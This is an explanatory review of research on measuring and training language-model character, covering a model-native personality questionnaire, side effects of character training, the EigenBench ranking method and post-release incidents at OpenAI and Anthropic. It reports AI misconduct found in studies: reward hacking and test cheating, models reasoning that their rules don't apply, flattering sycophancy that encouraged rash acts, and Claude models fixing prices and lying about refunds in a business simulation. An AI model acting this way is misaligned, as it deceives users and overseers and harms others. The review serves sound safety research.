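One possible reason for the gap between models' answers and their behavior is that human questionnaires ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with a new questionnaire about behavior already documented in language models. If the answers still didn't match behavior, the use of concepts borrowed from human questionnaires couldn't fully explain the gap.

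The questionnaire began with 12 candidate dimensions: agreeing with users, following instructions to the letter, confidence, refusal, verbosity, hedging, creativity, dwelling on worst cases, apologizing, taking initiative, warmth and self-disclosure. For each dimension, Contreras wrote 20 statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe observable habits, such as giving more background than the user asked for, and don't include words like "always" and "never".

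Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 rounds and kept the other 15 to check the result. A standard statistical rule gave 19 factors, but many were small and hard to interpret. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five.

One hundred statements stayed in the questionnaire because each loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on all the others.

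| Factor | Statements | What a high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user and engages |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request and withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests; cautious |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help |

### What the retention rule discards

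A statement that loads 0.55 on one factor and 0.35 on another fails the rule, even though it is closely related to both. A statement also fails if it has little in common with the rest, even if the models differ widely on it. Statements that every model answers alike can't load on any factor. Four of the 240 barely varied between models, and all four were dropped. Like the rule that led Karl and Fischer to drop the word "honest", this one applies regardless of whether a trait matters.

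The published list keeps 12 of the 20 statements about taking initiative, but only five about apologizing and four about dwelling on worst cases. Apologizing was one of the original 12 dimensions, but its five remaining statements are spread over Deference, Boldness and Verbosity. If retraining made a chatbot apologize constantly, no score would clearly show the change.

Contreras left the 60 scenarios out of the factor analysis because they use a different answer format, which can create a factor of its own, and because each concerns only one situation. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but it means all five factors come from models rating statements about themselves.

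Contreras ranked the models on each of the 12 dimensions, once by their self-ratings and once by their scenario choices, and found an average correlation of −0.067 between the two rankings. A model's rating of itself as a heavy hedger therefore gave essentially no information about whether it would choose the hedged response in a scenario. TRAIT replaced self-descriptions with scenarios, so its results may not be interchangeable with results from self-descriptions either.

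### Why the reliability figures are so high

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, ranged from 0.930 for Boldness to 0.974 for Deference. If the items have equal variances, it depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3/3.7 = 0.81. Thirty such items give 9/9.7 = 0.93, so a long scale can have a high alpha even when its items are only loosely related. Responsiveness has 29 statements and an alpha of 0.972, which implies an average correlation of about 0.54. The statements are clearly related, but alpha doesn't show what they have in common.

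One candidate is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The 25 models also took the BFI, and their Extraversion scores had an alpha of only 0.167. Contreras attributes this to models agreeing with statements that describe an extravert and also with ones that describe the opposite.

The new questionnaire gives little protection against this. On each of its five scales, agreeing with any statement moves the score in the same direction. A model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including one about following instructions exactly and another about treating them as only a starting point. A model that agreed with everything would score low on Responsiveness and Deference and high on the other three scales. Compared with the average model, Gemma 3 27B shows this pattern, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show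 the reverse.

Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the reliability figures, but reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between statements written in opposite directions. Acquiescence probably doesn't fully explain the figures, although the item list suggests that it contributes.

The factors were also stable across the two halves of the data. Contreras compared the loadings using a coefficient on which two factors are considered equivalent at 0.95 or above, and all five reached at least 0.957. But both halves come from the same 25 models, so the comparison shows that these models answer consistently, not that other models would produce the same factors. Without OpenAI's four models, the coefficient for Verbosity dropped to 0.611.

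A stricter test measures how well the five factors reproduce the correlations among the 100 statements. Contreras had set 0.90 as the minimum index value for an adequate fit, but the five factors scored 0.528, or 0.646 when statements could load on more than one factor.

The reliability figures also describe only differences between models. When Contreras calculated alpha from the 30 runs of a single model, most values were close to zero. Scores on statements that separate Gemma from Claude don't necessarily rise and fall together when the same model answers again. A company that retrains its chatbot therefore can't assume that the resulting changes will follow the five factors.

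### Self-reports against human ratings

To measure behavior, Contreras sent each model 20 casual prompts, five times each. In one prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, and in another, the user asks how many litter boxes two cats need. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses, using one statement for each factor. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every response except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

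| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Models' self-reports barely correlated with human ratings (0.09 on average). The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report placed it far below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report also placed it below average, but people rated it among the most guarded models.

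Noisy human ratings lower these correlations, and Contreras estimated by how much. A questionnaire's correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of 0.31 and the self-reports were almost perfectly stable, so the ceiling is about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of that. For Guardedness, the ceiling is 0.78 and the observed correlation is slightly negative, so noise can't explain the failure.

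The verbosity scale is only partly successful. With 25 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The scale asks mostly about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, which people may notice more than length.

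The Responsiveness row shows the risk of using one model to check another. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, so a researcher who checked the scale only against those judges would have concluded that it worked. The correlation was only 0.18 with ratings from people who saw some of the same responses. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), though it wouldn't be after a correction for testing five factors. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't account for it. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

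The human ratings are also limited, because twenty prompts, with only four chosen for each factor, can't bring out every habit, and individual raters often disagreed about Responsiveness and Deference. But the self-reports also didn't match word counts, which don't depend on anyone's judgment. The study gives good evidence that human trait words aren't the main cause of the gap.

### Four factors from one model's conversations

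*Persona Cartography* looked for factors differently. Llama 3.1 8B held 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scripts. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-choice questions. Factor analysis produced four factors: Tone, Initiative, Didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and Epistemic Caution.

| | Contreras | *Persona Cartography* |
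|---|---|---|
| What varies | 25 models | 2,500 conversations with one model |
| Items analyzed | 240 statements rated from 1 to 5 | 72 choices between two answers |
| Setting | A new conversation for every item | After 15 turns with a simulated user |
| Factors | Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness, Verbosity | Tone, Initiative, Didacticism, Epistemic Caution |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.87 |

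The most important difference is in the first row. Suppose one company's models hedge a lot and write long answers, while another's do neither. Across models, hedging and length will be positively correlated and may form one factor. But a single model may write its longest answers about code, where it hedges little, and its shortest about medicine, where it hedges a lot. Across that model's conversations, the two traits will be negatively correlated. Both analyses can be correct, because one describes how models differ and the other describes how one model's behavior varies with the conversation.

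A model can agree with two contradictory statements, but it can't choose both answers to a question with two options. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may therefore make answers to Contreras's statements correlate, but it can't do this to the 72 two-option items. A model might still favor whichever answer comes first.

A factor needs several related items. Contreras wrote 20 statements about refusal, and six of them became the core of the Guardedness factor. Statements about confidence and hedging might have formed a factor like Epistemic Caution, but they were spread across all five factors. Choosing 19 factors instead of five could have separated them.

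A third analysis, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, reports three clusters of traits, which account for about half of the variance. Its data came from judges' scores of models that the researchers had prompted or trained towards one trait at a time. The three analyses used different kinds of data and found different numbers of factors (three, four and five), so they don't establish an equivalent of the Big Five for language models.

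The four factors have some support beyond the original analysis. They partly reappeared with other models and when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questionnaire in place of Llama. When the team trained Llama to show more Initiative, its score on that factor rose, but its Epistemic Caution score fell. Training it to show less Initiative worked less well.

### Does a questionnaire written for models solve the coverage problem?

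There is a good case for writing new questions for models. Findeis and colleagues pointed out that Big Five tests don't cover habits such as refusal. None of Contreras's five factors correlated significantly with any Big Five Inventory (BFI) trait after correction for multiple tests.

Discarding every human trait would lose useful information, however. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* used known correlations between human traits to predict how training a model on one trait would change its others. The predictions correlated 0.32 with the observed changes, while the changes in different models correlated 0.69 with one another, so human psychology captures some of the pattern but far from all of it.

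New questions also reflect their writers' choices. Contreras drew the 12 dimensions from behavior that researchers had already documented, much as Findeis and colleagues did for their list. None of the 12 is about deception, seeking power or curiosity. The chatbot in this report's opening example could start inventing sources without changing any habit that the 100 statements describe.

Adding a statement such as "I make up sources" probably wouldn't help. Contreras avoided self-critical wording because models uniformly reject it. If all 25 models reject the statement, its ratings have no variance, so it loads on no factor and fails the retention rule. Self-report is therefore most likely to miss the traits that every model denies, a gap much like the one that refusals leave in persona vectors.

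*Persona Cartography* suggests using real conversations with many models to look for traits that human psychology wouldn't predict. More varied conversations would give unusual traits more chances to appear, but the analysis could still find only the traits its questions cover. Researchers would also need to compare the answers with what the models did in those conversations. The alphas of 0.72 to 0.87 can't replace that comparison, since Contreras's scales had higher alphas and still bore little relation to behavior.

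## What character training changes besides its target

Most tests of character training check whether the intended trait changed. Several 2026 experiments also measured traits the researchers had not tried to change, and many of those changed too.

An unexpected change can have several causes. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be warmer, and a judge then rates it as agreeing with users' mistakes more often. This may be a real side effect, with learning to be warm making the model more compliant. It may be a correlate of the target, because the company's description of warmth already included going along with the user. The training procedure may be responsible, in which case training on any other trait would have had the same effect. Or the model may be no more compliant than before, and the judge may be counting friendly wording as agreement. A better description of warmth would remove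 the correlate, but it wouldn't correct a fault in the procedure or the judge.

### The Big Five adapters and their control

*Persona Cartography* trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, one to raise it and one to lower it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing the original ones. Each adapter's constitution described the desired end of the trait, rejected the opposite end, and included an instruction not to vary the other four traits.

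In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait the most but also changed the other four. When the researchers combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each of those two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The combination's effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

Traits other than the target may shift partly because they correlate with it. The Big Five are not fully independent in people, and a teacher model that associates agreeableness with calm will tend to write agreeable answers that are also calm, so the student model learns both traits.

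The team also trained a control adapter with the same procedure, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. One later test measured how often Llama apologized after a user wrongly objected to its answer. The adapter for high agreeableness raised this rate, and the control raised it almost as much.

Compared with the control, most of the increase in excessive apologizing seems to come from something the adapters have in common, rather than from agreeableness. The researchers suggest that the instruction not to vary may have changed how the model answers, or that another part of the procedure may be responsible. The control also affected how much frustration Gemma 3 27B showed on impossible problems.

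A five-trait inventory would not have revealed the apologies. In this study, agreeableness covers trust, compliance and altruism, so one habit has little weight in the total. The control's constitution had the same gap, because it contained instructions to hold five broad traits steady but none about apologizing. The researchers found the problem only because they had both a control and a test from outside the inventory.

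The researchers also looked for a shared effect in the weights. They ran a principal component analysis on eleven points, the original model and the ten adapters. The last of the ten components separated the original model from all the adapters, which is what a bias common to the whole procedure would do. This is weak evidence of such a bias, since some direction will always separate one point from ten others in a ten-dimensional space. When they shifted the adapters along this component to try to improve them, the adapters stopped expressing their traits.

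### Training on nothing in particular

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* tests the effect of the procedure more directly by fine-tuning each of three models three times on data that resembled the paper's trait datasets but was not designed to bring out any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did.

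They also calculated a figure they call drift:

drift in trait B = average change in B over all runs that targeted a different trait

The table shows three of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B, measured in standard deviations of the rescaled judge scores.

| Trait | Drift | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |

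The pattern of drift across the 24 traits closely matched the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model (a correlation of 0.88). Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo part of the character that earlier training gave the model.

Drift makes individual side effects harder to identify. Training towards cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models. Cooperation may account for only part of that increase, because this compliance rose in Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 0.56 across all training targets. The study also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

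The model that writes the training answers can also affect the trained model's traits. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B shifted towards the traits of the model that had written its training data, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71 for two of these models. For a third, the correlation of 0.38 was no better than chance. But when *Persona Cartography* replaced its teacher with a different model, the adapters behaved much the same.

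### How EigenBench turns judgments into scores

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, describe a way to rank models by how well their responses fit a constitution, without human labels. The models judge one another:

1. Two models answer the same scenario without seeing the constitution.
2. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and then picks the one that fits better or declares a tie. It does not know which models wrote the answers. It judges them in both orders, and contradictory picks count as a tie.
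3. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties converts many such choices into a trust matrix, T. The entry for judge *i* and model *j* is roughly the probability that *i* would choose *j*'s answer as the best in the whole group.
4. The final score of each model is an average of the judges' trust in it, in which every judge counts in proportion to its own score.

For model *j* in a group of N models, the formulas are:

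t(j) = sum over all judges i of t(i) × T(i, j)

Elo(j) = 1500 + 400 × log10(N × t(j))

The scores are defined in terms of one another, but the equations have exactly one solution in which they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two models. Model A gives 0.8 of its trust to its own answers and 0.2 to B's, while B divides its trust equally. A simple average would give A a score of 0.65. In EigenBench, t(A) = 0.8 × t(A) + 0.5 × t(B), so t(A) is 5/7, or about 0.71, and t(B) is about 0.29. Their Elo scores are 1562 and 1403. A scores higher than the simple average because its judgments, which favor its own answers, count for more than B's.

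The weighting assumes that a model whose behavior fits the constitution better is also a better judge of other models. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that whether this holds depends on the constitution. They expect kind models to be good judges of kindness, but see no reason for plainspoken models to be good judges of plain speaking. In their tests, EigenBench's judgments closely matched those of human evaluators.

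### Eleven constitutions, each scored on all eleven

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a paper on the program of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, applies EigenBench to the eleven personas from Open Character Training. Each model is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B taken from the end of the first training stage. The "goodness" constitution is the one for the flourishing persona.

The results form an eleven-by-eleven matrix. Each column is a model trained on one constitution, and each row is a constitution that the judges used. Each row comes from a separate EigenBench run with 15 models: the eleven trained ones, the original Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 200 moral dilemmas, many about an AI system deciding whether to deceive people or exceed its authority.

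The paper measures drift by comparing each trained model with the original one:

cell (i, j) = Elo under constitution i of the model trained on j − Elo under constitution i of the original model

The 11 cells on the diagonal show the intended effects, and the other 110 show possible side effects. A cell of +156 means the trained model received 10^(156/400), or about 2.5, times as much of the judges' weighted trust as the original. The table lists the largest and smallest intended effects and the main results off the diagonal.

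| Constitution used by the judges | Constitution used in training | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 |
| Humor | Humor | +226 |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +140 |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +52 |
| Goodness | Each of the other ten | Below 0 |

The average on the diagonal was +156, so the training generally worked. But every constitution except the goodness one lowered the model's score on goodness, even the loving one. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that Qwen's earlier training had already made it helpful, honest and harmless, so there was little room to improve and almost any further training would do damage.

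That explanation attributes the losses to the procedure and fits the drift towards the base model in Qwen3.5-9B. But some losses could equally be correlates, because the goodness constitution's harsh truths conflict with the loving constitution's gentleness, and the sycophantic constitution tells the model to overlook the user's mistakes. The matrix has no column for a model trained on a neutral constitution, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

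The goodness and love personas both raised broadly positive traits among the 144 trait words. But when judges used the full constitutions, training on either one lowered the model's score on the other. Scoring against a whole constitution can therefore reveal a conflict that is easy to miss in a list of single words.

### Did sarcasm training make the model malicious?

The sarcastic model scored higher on misalignment than the model trained to be misaligned. The paper calls this a harmful generalization of an apparently harmless trait, but its examples suggest that the high score is partly due to the judges.

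In one scenario, an AI system that controls a city's traffic considers hiding its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model mocked the idea, calling the system an "autonomous traffic dictator". The judge took the mockery as approval and concluded that the model preferred concealment and manipulation. In another case, the model suggested installing a proper fail-safe, which the judge described as shifting responsibility.

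EigenBench's weighting may add to the problem. A model with a high misalignment score has more influence as a judge of misalignment, so the sarcastic and misaligned models' judgments both counted for more in that row than the original Qwen's did. *Side Effects of Character Training* acknowledges that misaligned models may be poor judges of anything and suggests giving all judges equal weight for such constitutions.

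However, the judges did not always misread irony. When a system prompt made the original model sarcastic, the judges treated its answers as an obvious performance, and its misalignment score did not show the same rise. The trained model's sarcasm may be darker or harder to recognize. One of its answers told the user to "go ahead" and fabricate errors, which a reader who missed the irony could take as advice. Human ratings of the same responses would show how much of the +140 remains.

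Prompting is not a reliable substitute for training in such experiments. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the model's mathematical score by 223 points, but using the constitution as a prompt lowered it by 26. The misalignment prompt raised Qwen's goodness score because Qwen refused to act misaligned and gave principled answers instead.

All the cells in the matrix come from one small Qwen model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that Gemma models take on a trained character much more readily than Qwen models. Training them to avoid risk also changed some related preferences but not others. The side effects could therefore be quite different in another model family.

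### A trained character under later reinforcement learning

Developers often follow character training with reinforcement learning, which may reward behavior that conflicts with the intended character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers taught the model five rules: be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two served as markers because the original model had neither preference.

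The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After character training, the researchers trained the models again, this time rewarding them for breaking a rule. One form of this second training rewarded answers to harmful requests that came in a particular disguise, and the other rewarded passing coding tests, including by cheating.

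| Test | After character training, compared with the original model | After the model earned rewards for breaking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the listed cheeses | Rose to nearly always | Mostly survived |
| Choosing American companies | Rose to nearly always | Often eroded |
| Gaming the grading of short, mostly non-coding tasks | Fell | Still about half as common as in the original model after the same training |
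| Cheating on coding tasks with contradictory tests | About the same on one benchmark | Rose |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | Fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4% | Rose to about the same level as in the original model after the same training |
| Harmful actions as an agent | Rose from 2.4% to 9.6% and 6.5% in two models; no clear change in the third | Rose, especially after rewards for harmful answers |
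| Lying on factual questions | Fell at first, then returned close to the original level | Barely rose after rewards for harmful answers; rose in one model after rewards for cheating |
| Knowledge and instruction-following | Fell at first, then recovered | Dipped slightly |

Whether character training appears to help therefore depends on which tests a developer runs. It looks successful on the disguised requests and harmful on the agent test, and it has almost no lasting effect on the lying test. A developer who measured lying only halfway through would have reported an improvement that later disappeared.

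Khursheed and colleagues also trained models with similar reinforcement learning that did not deliberately reward misbehavior. The preference for America often weakened under this training as well, so it can weaken without a reward for breaking rules. The rate of harmful actions as an agent, however, did not rise after ordinary coding practice, and it was 6 to 11 percentage points lower after training on harmless prompts than after training that rewarded harmful answers. This is good evidence that the reward for misbehavior caused the increase in harmful actions.

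In the model whose constitution simply assigned the rules, the rate of lying rose from 18.6 to 29.4 percent after training that rewarded cheating. With ordinary coding training instead, it rose to 25.2 percent, so more than half of the increase may come from reinforcement learning on code in general.

Character training slowed the learning of harmful answers. Halfway through, the character-trained models answered 60 percent of the disguised requests harmfully, compared with 82 percent for the original model, although the gap had largely closed by the end. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

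The models' reasoning also changed. By the end of the training that rewarded harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model. Few inventories would have an entry for this habit, and the researchers found it because they had a judge read the reasoning as well as the answers. Part of the difference may be related to the training target, since a model that has learned explicit rules has more rules to argue against.

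In a test for subtle misalignment, the judge flagged 1.0 percent of the original model's answers and 40.5 percent of those from the model trained on loyalty to America. Of that model's 81 flagged answers, 74 were politically sensitive, and Khursheed and colleagues concluded that the judge was too strict about a pro-America stance. The higher rate was therefore partly due to a trait that the training was supposed to produce.

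The researchers therefore reported only severe misalignment in their main results. But the model trained on rules without reasons had 65 flagged answers out of 200, and 29 of those were not politically sensitive. Those 29 are 14.5 percent of all its answers, still far above the original model's rate. The judge's strictness accounts for most of the increase in one model but not in the other.

A second judge might not have exposed the problem. Khursheed and colleagues rechecked four other measures with a different judge and found close agreement (kappas from 0.88 to 0.99). But both judges followed the same written criteria, so they could agree and still be too strict in the same way.

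Most of these evaluations also used a single setting for how much the model reasons. In Kaplan's medical fine-tuning experiment, that setting affected acceptance of human oversight as well as power-seeking. Acceptance showed a clear drop only with reasoning off, where it fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when at least three quarters of the training answers were harmful.

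## Changes that were found only after release

Companies compare a new model with the old one before release, much as researchers do in training experiments. But OpenAI has described two cases in which its tests did not stop a change in ChatGPT's character from reaching users, who noticed it. Anthropic has briefly described a third case, in which training in business skills made a Claude model less honest.

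### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers and asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

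An increase of 175 percent means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and a large relative increase in a rare word is easy to dismiss. If one response in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would do so afterwards, and someone who read 500 responses from each version would probably find no goblins.

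Mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and each personality had its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" told the model to be playful and enthusiastic and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives each group's rate relative to the average:

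Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = about 78

Goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Nerdy caused the difference, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

The training records are better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The score that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out among the reward signals. It tended to be higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. That percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

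The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread. As mentions increased during training in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over from one setting to the other, and that reusing its answers could then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of those answers mention goblins.
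2. The model mentions goblins more often in its next answers.
3. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins even more readily.

The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples with the two words, as one would expect from such a loop, though the parallel increase could also have come from a second reward that favored creatures everywhere. A further search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

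OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered out training examples containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

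Measuring broad traits such as "playful" or "humorous" would have helped little, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness and a higher score would have looked like success. In the 144-word test, "poetic" ranked far lower for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4o, so readers might have expected fewer fanciful metaphors at a time when mentions of goblins were increasing.

A narrower entry, such as "repeats pet words or images", might have caught the goblin habit if a judge had compared many responses from the same model. A judge who sees one response at a time cannot recognize repetition across conversations, and a single mention of a goblin can be charming. The simplest check would be to count every word in the old and new models' answers and look at the words whose frequency changed most. Nobody would need to think of goblins in advance, although someone would still have to separate the tics from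 legitimate uses of words like "frog".

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a more serious problem seven months before the GPT-5.1 complaints. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

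The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not isolate the effect of each change.

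Before the release, the model went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
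| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |

Expert testers came closest to finding the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but hands-on testing did not explicitly include it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good evaluation results and favorable user reactions, and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

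OpenAI had considered sycophancy, but the tests that could have stopped the release did not cover it. The company's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

The A/B test had a different weakness because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating the update had just added as a reward. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will also win it from the people in the test. Including more users would have made the measure of approval more precise, but it would not have shown why they approved.

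OpenAI's staff monitored early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and they changed its system prompt late that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days of exposure mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

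That first account promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the longer one, OpenAI announced broader changes to how it approves releases:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
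- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests address a fault that had already occurred. They would not have detected the habit of mentioning goblins that appeared later that year. Volunteers and expert testers can report a habit that nobody has named yet. The decision to let qualitative evidence block a launch may be the most useful change, because testers had sensed a problem in April but had no score to support them.

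A judge scoring ordinary responses for sycophancy would probably have caught this change. Narrower entries would have caught only parts of it. "Compliments the user's question", one of the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics, covers the flattery. "Agrees with user even if factually incorrect" would miss a model that encourages someone to quit a job in anger, because the user has not made a factual mistake. The test would also have needed prompts from users who are angry, doubtful or about to do something rash.

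Inventory entries such as "friendlier" or "warm" could have made matters worse, because their scores would probably have risen and a developer who wanted a friendly chatbot would have counted the increase as progress. Asking the model to describe itself would have been no safer, since models tend to reject unflattering statements about themselves.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

The GPT-4o update changed a trait that no release test measured. In Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the trait that changed was honesty, which Anthropic measures in several ways.

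Anthropic gives a short account in its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, a long report on tests run before release. Part of Opus 4.7's training had focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as software that tries to cheat the model. Anthropic reports that it discovered this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

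Anthropic explains that it monitors how different training environments affect its models, but it does not give the date of the discovery or the test that led to it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card and places the discovery after the model's deployment. Anthropic's explanation appears in a passage about tests by Andon Labs, an outside company, so those tests may have contributed to the discovery.

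Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and negotiates with suppliers by email, and its score is its final bank balance. In a related version, the Arena, models compete with one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in these simulations the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct.

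Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, it finished with $2,992, while Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937. Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to gullibility and weaker bargaining. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it paid suppliers about twice the price.

Some of the difference may instead come from forgetting. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. When both models ran at "High" effort, the gap shrank from $7,945 to $2,184.

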